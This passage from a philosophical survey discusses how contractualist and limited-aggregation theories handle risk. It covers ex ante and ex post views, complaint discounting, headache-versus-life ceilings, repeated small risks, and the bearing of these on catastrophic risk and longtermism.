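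### Deciding as if we knew

Defenders of the ex post view need to explain how outcomes can guide a choice we make before we know them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) gave one answer in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, using a case in which Teresa can treat two boys, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. One medicine will leave both with a considerable impairment (a well-being of 0.8). The other will leave one boy with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to get either result. Each boy's expected well-being with the risky medicine is therefore 0.825, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it.

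Suppose that Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. If she knew whether Adam or Bill would be the unlucky one, she would choose the equal medicine for his sake, whichever man it was. She can therefore work out that she would choose it with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it irrational not to choose it now.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve connect the case to a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms for each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that public officials should not treat a slightly better prospect for each woman as enough to justify a policy.

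Their rule protects the person in the last glass box, and it favours taking Bob's leg in Dust and Wheel. Its main weakness is that it seldom applies. In Guns, full information might show that no gun would fire, in which case we should spare Bob, so the rule gives no verdict. Strictly, it gives no verdict between Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 2 either, because there is a tiny chance that Vaccine 2 would kill nobody.

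Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, argues from a similar principle that the ex ante view is inconsistent. Someone who follows the view may choose an option knowing that they will later wish they had chosen differently, whoever the victims turn out to be, and might even pay to reverse the choice. Frick replies that if the choice was right, learning the victims' names gives us no reason to regret it. Rüger finds this reply much less attractive when we can see in advance that every possible discovery would count against the choice.

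Steuwer's objection concerns the idea that people accept such gambles only because they lack information. This is true in Dust, where a fully informed guardian of the person with the gene would object. In Wheel, there is nothing more to know before the wheel spins, so even a fully informed Californian could reasonably accept the risk.

### Complaints of the worst-off person

To deal with cases like Guns, an ex post contractualist can assign complaints to positions instead of people, such as the position of whoever is worst off in each possible outcome. In Wheel the worst-off Californian is certain to die, so the complaint of death has its full strength. In Guns the worst-off Californian has a 63 per cent chance of dying, so the complaint is discounted to 63 per cent of its full strength. According to Rüger, Otsuka's approach is similar and discounts a complaint by the probability that someone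 will be in a position to raise it. Rüger's own rule is to minimize the expected strength of the strongest complaint. If a complaint of death has a strength of 10 and a complaint of losing a leg has a strength of 2, the expected strengths in Guns are about 6.3 and 2, so under this rule Bob should lose his leg.

Steuwer tests this approach with a fourth case, Gas. The government can release a gas over California that has a 1 in 40 million chance of becoming toxic and killing everyone in the state. The expected number of deaths is still one, but the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. The discounted complaint is therefore trivial, and the approach permits the release. An ex post contractualist could avoid this result by adding up forty million trivial complaints, but the same reasoning would let the football fans in Scanlon's Transmitter Room add up theirs against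 Jones. The approach was supposed to protect statistical victims as well as identified ones, but it fails when they would all die together.

Another of Steuwer's cases is even more awkward. Every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted water unless the authorities add a chemical that has an independent 1 in 40 million chance of killing each person. The chance of at least one death in the state is 63 per cent, which makes the complaint of the worst-off person stronger than a complaint about a finger, so the state may not use the chemical. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, the chance is only just over 1 per cent, so the county may use it. If every county were that small, they could all use the chemical, even though each resident would face the same risk that the state may not impose.

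Rüger published a survey of the field, *Contractualism and Risk*, in 2025. That December, Zameska (2025) answered part of Steuwer's criticism in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Steuwer counts it against ex post contractualists if they cannot treat Gas like Wheel, since both have one expected death. Zameska thinks contractualists should not expect equal treatment for equal expected losses. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a 1 in 6 chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box, because we owe a justification to the person facing the revolver, and there may be nobody in the box to owe one to. This may justify some priority for people we know to exist, but it does much less to explain Gas, since all forty million Californians certainly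 exist.

### Mixed views

Suikkanen keeps ex post complaints at full strength but lets people complain about both the harms they suffered and the risks they faced. In the choice between Vaccines 1 and 2, a child with a paralysed leg can complain of the paralysis and of having faced it with certainty. A child who dies after receiving Vaccine 2 can complain of death and of a 0.1 per cent risk of death. If complaints about risk are strong enough, the paralysed child's combined complaint is stronger and we should choose Vaccine 2.

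Complaints about risk would have to be very strong to outweigh the difference in actual harm. On Rüger's numbers, the paralysis counts for 2 and the death for 8. If we measure each risk by its expected loss, the paralysed child's complaint is 4 (2 for the harm and 2 for the risk), and the dead child's is just over 8. For the paralysed child to have the stronger complaint, we would have to give risk about three times the weight of actual harm. It is hard to see why being at risk of paralysis should be so much worse than being paralysed.

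Suikkanen leaves the weight open and says that for any plausible set of verdicts, some version of the theory will produce it. He presents this as an advantage, because no counterexample of this kind can refute every version. But we then have to decide which policies are right before we can set the weight, so the theory gives little help with a case we are unsure about.

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that it is a mistake to use one model of risk for every case. Sometimes people whose claims might conflict after the event have a duty to waive those claims for the sake of others. Their claims then do not conflict when we act, and we should judge by people's prospects. Where they have no such duty and we know that their claims conflict, we should judge by outcomes.

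Rüger objects that the lines between types of risky case are either blurred or morally unimportant. Steuwer considers the suggestion that a vaccine is permissible because everyone has better prospects with it, and replies that vaccination would still be permissible even if a few people, whom we cannot identify, could not benefit from it. Walen could say that those few have a duty to waive their claims. But then we could not choose a model until we knew how much risk people must accept for one another's benefit, which is a large part of what we hoped to learn from a theory of risk.

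## 2018 to 2026: limited aggregation, repeated risks and small risks to many people

People can refuse to add up headaches against a life without being contractualists, but they still have to decide what to do about risk. Seth Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* (2018), tries to reconcile three judgements that many of them share:

- We should save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches.
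- If a risk of death is small enough, we should cure enough headaches rather than remove the risk.
- We may keep running risks of this kind, even though somebody will almost certainly die in the long run.

Suppose that each time we cure a large batch of headaches, we leave somebody with a 1 per cent risk of death, and that we do this 300 times. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, and we should expect three deaths. The only benefit is headache relief, which by the first judgement could never justify a single death. Yet people often accept small risks of death for minor benefits in ordinary life. Lazar mentions people who take a painkiller before driving, although its rare side effects will eventually make one of them lose control of a car. Lazar adds that advances in artificial intelligence have created a demand for ethical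 theories formal enough to handle risk.

### A ceiling on the value of headaches

In this debate, moral absolutism is the view that some considerations, such as saving a life, cannot be outweighed by any number of lesser ones. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that such views cannot deal with risk, and Michael Huemer extended the objection in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). Chad Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018) distinguishes several arguments within the objection.

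If an absolutist gives a life infinite value, even a one in a trillion chance of saving one is infinitely valuable, so we could never treat a headache while we had any chance of saving someone instead. And if almost everything we do has some chance of causing a death, almost all our options are equally and infinitely bad, whether they are reckless or careful.

The absolutist could instead ignore risks below some threshold, such as 1 per cent. Then we could ignore each of two independent risks of 0.6 per cent, but not the combined risk of about 1.2 per cent. Whether we may take both would depend on whether we think about them separately or together.

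One of Lee-Stronach's two replies keeps a probability threshold but bases it on what helps people decide well. Suppose an official can raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a harm of 1,000 to pedestrians, or keep the current one, with a 45 per cent chance of a harm of 2. The expected harms are 1 and 0.9, so an official who always puts safety first must keep the current limit, however much passengers would enjoy the extra speed. Lee-Stronach thinks the official should ignore the 0.1 per cent chance, because people who attend to every remote possibility make worse decisions. But that reason applies only to people with limited time and ability, as Lee-Stronach recognizes. An official who ignores the chance also chooses the option with the greater expected harm.

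Lazar and Lee-Stronach's *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) gives the other reply, which needs no threshold. It uses orthodox expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Lee-Stronach's thesis develops a model of this kind in which each headache cured adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling, H, but never reaches it. Saving a life has a finite value, L, at least as high as H, so curing any number of headaches is worth less than saving a life.

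Let p be the probability that we would succeed in saving the life. Trying to save it is then worth pL. Curing n headaches for certain is worth h(n), which is always less than H. The headaches win if h(n) is greater than pL, and this is possible only if pL is less than H. Dividing both sides by L gives the condition:

p < H/L

If the chance of saving a life is below that probability, a large enough number of headaches outweighs it; otherwise, no number does. In Lee-Stronach's example, a donor can fund aspirin or mosquito nets. Saving a life is worth 10 and relieving the headaches is worth about 5, but the nets are so badly made that they have only a 1 per cent chance of saving anyone. The nets are worth 0.1, so the donor should buy the aspirin.

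How much protection a life gets depends on the height of the ceiling, H. Lee-Stronach's graph sets H at 10, the same as the value of a life, L, so H/L is 1 and enough headaches can outweigh any rescue that is less than certain. Even a 99 per cent chance of saving someone is worth only 9.9. Since no real rescue is quite certain, a life would get very little protection. If H were 1, no number of headaches could outweigh a rescue with at least a 10 per cent chance of success. An absolutist should therefore put the ceiling well below L, though the mathematics does not determine how far below.

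### The second donation

Now suppose the donor unexpectedly receives the same amount of money again. If the headaches already cured count towards the ceiling, another round of aspirin is worth only about 0.001, and the donor should buy nets. If they don't count, the aspirin is again worth 5, and the donor should buy more of it.

The 300 risky choices raise the same difficulty. Using Lee-Stronach's values, if we consider each choice separately, we should cure the headaches every time, because curing them is worth 5 and the chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1. If we consider all 300 choices together, curing the headaches is worth less than 10, while the three lives we would expect to save are worth 30. The model can therefore support Lazar's second judgement about each choice while contradicting the third about the series.

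Lee-Stronach rejects two simple solutions. If we always evaluated actions separately, a donor could create more moral value by paying in monthly instalments than by giving the same sum at once, even though both would cure the same headaches. If we always evaluated actions together, the value of curing a headache today could depend on every headache anyone had cured before.

Lee-Stronach instead suggests counting actions together when they decide between competing claims, including claims that compete over time. If the person who needed a net last time still needs one, we count the headaches we have already cured, and our second donation should go towards the net. If a different person is now in danger, we no longer count those headaches.

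This gives us a reason to treat the 300 choices separately if each endangers a different person. We could also justify exposing 300 people to one risk each more easily than exposing one person to all 300, although we should expect three deaths in the first case and 0.95 in the second. An ex ante contractualist might welcome that result, since no one in the larger group bears much risk. Anyone who started from the view that preventing headaches does not justify a death will find it much harder to accept.

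### Combining prospects and outcomes

Lazar's 2018 paper instead uses a person's prospects to determine whether they have a claim, and the possible outcomes for other people to determine what can override it. Whether someone has an ex ante claim depends on whether they would be required to accept their risk to prevent the harms that others would otherwise be expected to suffer. This extends Voorhoeve's test of relevance but changes it by allowing relevant harms to many people to combine and remove one person's claim.

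To make the comparison, we first ask whether each competing harm, before discounting for its probability, is serious enough to be relevant to the person's risk. We then discount the relevant harms by their probabilities and add them up. If the total outweighs a set of claims, we set those claims aside. If no claims remain, we choose the option with the most expected well-being, after giving any extra weight to considerations such as priority for the worst off.

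| People at risk of death | Competing harm | Who has an ex ante claim? | What we should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, 9 in 10 | Any number of people with a 9 in 10 risk of a headache | Xavier | Protect Xavier |
| Xavier, 1 in 10,000 | Ten million people with a 9 in 10 risk of a headache | The ten million | Prevent the headaches |
| 9,000 people, 1 in 10,000 each | The same headache risks, repeated 9,000 times | Nobody | Produce the most expected well-being, which can mean preventing the headaches |
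| Xavier, 1 in 2 | Ten million people with a 1 in a million risk of death | Xavier, but ten expected deaths outweigh the claim | Protect the ten million |

The first three rows match Lazar's three judgements. In the third row, nobody at risk of death has a claim, because each would be required to accept such a small risk to prevent so many headaches. The people with headaches have no claims either, because each would be required to accept a headache to prevent 0.9 expected deaths. In the last row, the ex ante view would protect one person at high risk while many more die, and the principle avoids this result.

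The drawback is that the first judgement no longer protects everyone. Suppose we know that one person in a billion will die if we cure the headaches, but not which person. Nobody has an ex ante claim, so enough headaches can outweigh the death. Lazar accepts this, because claims concern how we treat one another and so depend on what we know. A phone call to the right person in Brazil might prevent a murder today, but you wrong nobody by not making it, because you don't know whom to call.

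That comparison helps less than it first appears to. In the Brazilian case, you don't know how to prevent the death. In the other case, you know you can prevent it by leaving the headaches untreated, but you don't know whose life you would save.

### A dilemma about possible outcomes

An ex post view that considers only the worst-off person in each outcome has trouble with risks that harm either everyone or no one, such as the gas that might kill all forty million Californians. In *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* (2021), Steuwer considers a version designed to avoid this. It counts every claim people would have in each possible state of the world, discounted by that state's probability. If the gas turned toxic, forty million people would have claims, which together amount to one expected death after discounting.

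Anyone who accepts limited aggregation must still decide which of these claims may be added up. Steuwer argues that neither available answer works.

Suppose first that we test relevance separately within each state of the world. Anne is trapped in a mine and almost certainly alive, and we must choose between rescuing her and treating a vast number of sore throats. If Anne is alive, the sore throats are irrelevant. But if she is already dead, nobody has a stronger claim, so the sore throats count. Even after we discount them for the low probability that she is dead, enough sore throats will outweigh Anne's life.

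Lazar finds the same fault in a simple expected-value version of limited aggregation. Xavier has a 99 per cent chance of needing treatment to survive, and there is an independent 1 in 10 chance that a billion other people will have headaches. If a life is worth a million headaches, treating Xavier has an expected value of 990,000 headaches. The headaches count only if Xavier turns out to be well and the others ill, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Treating the headaches therefore has an expected value of 1,000,000, so this version favours treating them over treating Xavier.

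The alternative is to compare claims across different states of the world. If we compare them before discounting for probability, even a tiny chance that Anne is alive makes everyone else's lesser claims irrelevant. We would have to attempt a nearly hopeless rescue rather than relieve any number of people of moderate chronic pain.

Steuwer's example for the version that discounts claims first is a sinking ship with 10,000 people aboard. There is a 50 per cent chance that one of them is still alive, but we don't know which one. Each person's claim shrinks to 1 in 20,000 of its full strength and may no longer exclude small benefits to others. A single named person with a 50 per cent chance of being alive would have a claim strong enough to exclude those benefits. So this version also favours identified victims, which ex post views were supposed to avoid.

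One might reply that all the possible survivors belong in a single category, "someone on the ship is alive", because it doesn't matter morally who they are. Steuwer changes the case so that each of the 10,000 would suffer a different harm, ranging from the loss of a limb to death. These possibilities differ in morally important ways, so we can no longer put them in a single category. We might then have to attempt a rescue if everyone would lose a limb, but not if some would suffer something worse.

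Steuwer thinks this also casts doubt on Lazar's principle, because the principle includes ex post interests. But Lazar's principle protects Anne, since it compares a sore throat with her near-certain prospect of death instead of testing relevance within each outcome. The ship case is harder for the principle, because no passenger has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being saved. Enough small benefits to other people could therefore prevail, as they could on Frick's ex ante view.

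### A death divided into a million risks

Joe Horton argued in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) that risk and repeated choice refute limited aggregation, and that we should accept unlimited aggregation. In a lottery that illustrates the problem, a million people each hold a ticket, and the holder of the winning ticket will die. For each person in turn, you can either cancel their ticket or cure a million migraines.

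Each ticket carries only a one in a million risk of death, so you should apparently cure the migraines every time. By the end you will have cured a trillion migraines and let one person die. If you had faced a single choice between that person's life and a trillion migraines, limited aggregation would have required you to save the life.

Someone who condemns the separate choices would also have to condemn driving to a pharmacy for aspirin, but accepting the whole series means having to explain why a life stops taking priority over migraines once we divide the risk into small enough pieces.

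In *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021), Patrick Wu replies that Horton relies on disputable principles about sequences of choices. Horton's argument needs a principle that extends a verdict on each choice to the whole series, or a verdict on the series to a single act with the same result. Such principles can fail. For example, you may decline any one charity appeal, but you have probably done something wrong if you decline every one for your whole life.

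This shows that Horton's argument isn't a straightforward proof, but it doesn't yet explain the lottery, where the same person dies and the same migraines disappear whether you make one choice or a million. Lazar suggests that supporters of ex post claims could look for a theory of how an act's permissibility depends on the series it belongs to, but calls this "drawing a long bow".

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Tomi Francis (2024) defends the distinction between identified and statistical deaths that Horton finds bizarre. On this view, trivial harms can never outweigh identified deaths but can sometimes outweigh statistical ones. Francis's example is in-flight entertainment. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and the industry that makes seat-back screens accounts for roughly 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is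 proportional to economic activity, the screens cause about 100 to 330 deaths a year. Few people think it obvious that we should stop making them. The case for stopping would seem much stronger if making them instead released a chemical that would kill several known people with a rare allergy.

The example makes Lazar's third judgement more convincing, but it may not show that identification matters morally. Most people have never thought about deaths from seat-back screens and might react differently if they saw the figures.

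### A hundred deaths or a small risk to millions

Francis applies these ideas to a case that resembles a choice between treating patients now and preparing for an unlikely pandemic. One hundred Texans will certainly die unless we save them, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all eight million residents of New York will die. We know everyone's name, and we can either save the Texans or remove the risk to New York.

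Removing the risk to New York would save 800 lives in expectation (8,000,000 ÷ 10,000), so an aggregator would protect the New Yorkers. The standard ex ante view favours the Texans, because on that view a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is too small to weigh against a certain death. Common ex post views also favour the Texans, because there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone in New York will die. Francis thinks both kinds of view are wrong.

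The argument begins with a lottery that will certainly kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers. It seems clear that we should stop the lottery rather than save one Californian from death, so each New Yorker's claim must be relevant even though each faces only a 1 in 10,000 risk. Francis holds that a claim's relevance can't depend on how many other people have similar claims, or on whether they would all be harmed together. If it could, we would no longer be considering people one at a time. The New Yorkers' claims must therefore stay relevant when each faces the same risk but they would all die together.

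Francis argues that a claim's power to remain in the count depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, while its power to exclude other claims depends on the person's expected loss. Each New Yorker might die, so their claims remain in the count against the Texans'. When we add up the expected losses, 800 deaths outweigh 100. But a tiny risk of death can't exclude less serious harms, so we may still drive someone with a broken finger to hospital.

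Lazar's principle implies the same verdict about New York, since 800 expected deaths outweigh the Texans' claims. It does so by allowing groups to defeat an individual's claim, whereas Francis determines relevance by comparing individuals.

Francis's use of the worst possible harm creates its own problem, because almost any minor complaint carries a tiny risk of death. A migraine, for example, might cause a fatal fall. Taken literally, Francis's rule would count migraines against a certain death because of that remote possibility, and enough migraines could then outweigh the death. Francis could disregard sufficiently remote possibilities, but that would bring back the problem of choosing a threshold.

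The New York case also bears on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a major moral priority. Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) that limits on aggregation weaken the case for reducing catastrophic risks to future people. Suppose we could either save 100 people now or reduce by one in ten million the chance of a catastrophe that would kill ten billion people in a later century. The second option saves 1,000 lives in expectation. But it improves each future person's chances by only one in ten million, and it has the same chance of helping anyone at all. Both standard views therefore favour saving the 100 people now.

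Francis's argument offers a reply. If a small risk of death is relevant to a certain death, the claims of the ten billion count, and together they outweigh those of the 100. The reply works best for people who will exist whatever we do. If the catastrophe would prevent future generations from being born, we would first have to decide whether people who never exist can have claims. Someone who denies this could protect New York and still agree with Curran about much of the value that longtermists hope to secure by preventing extinction.
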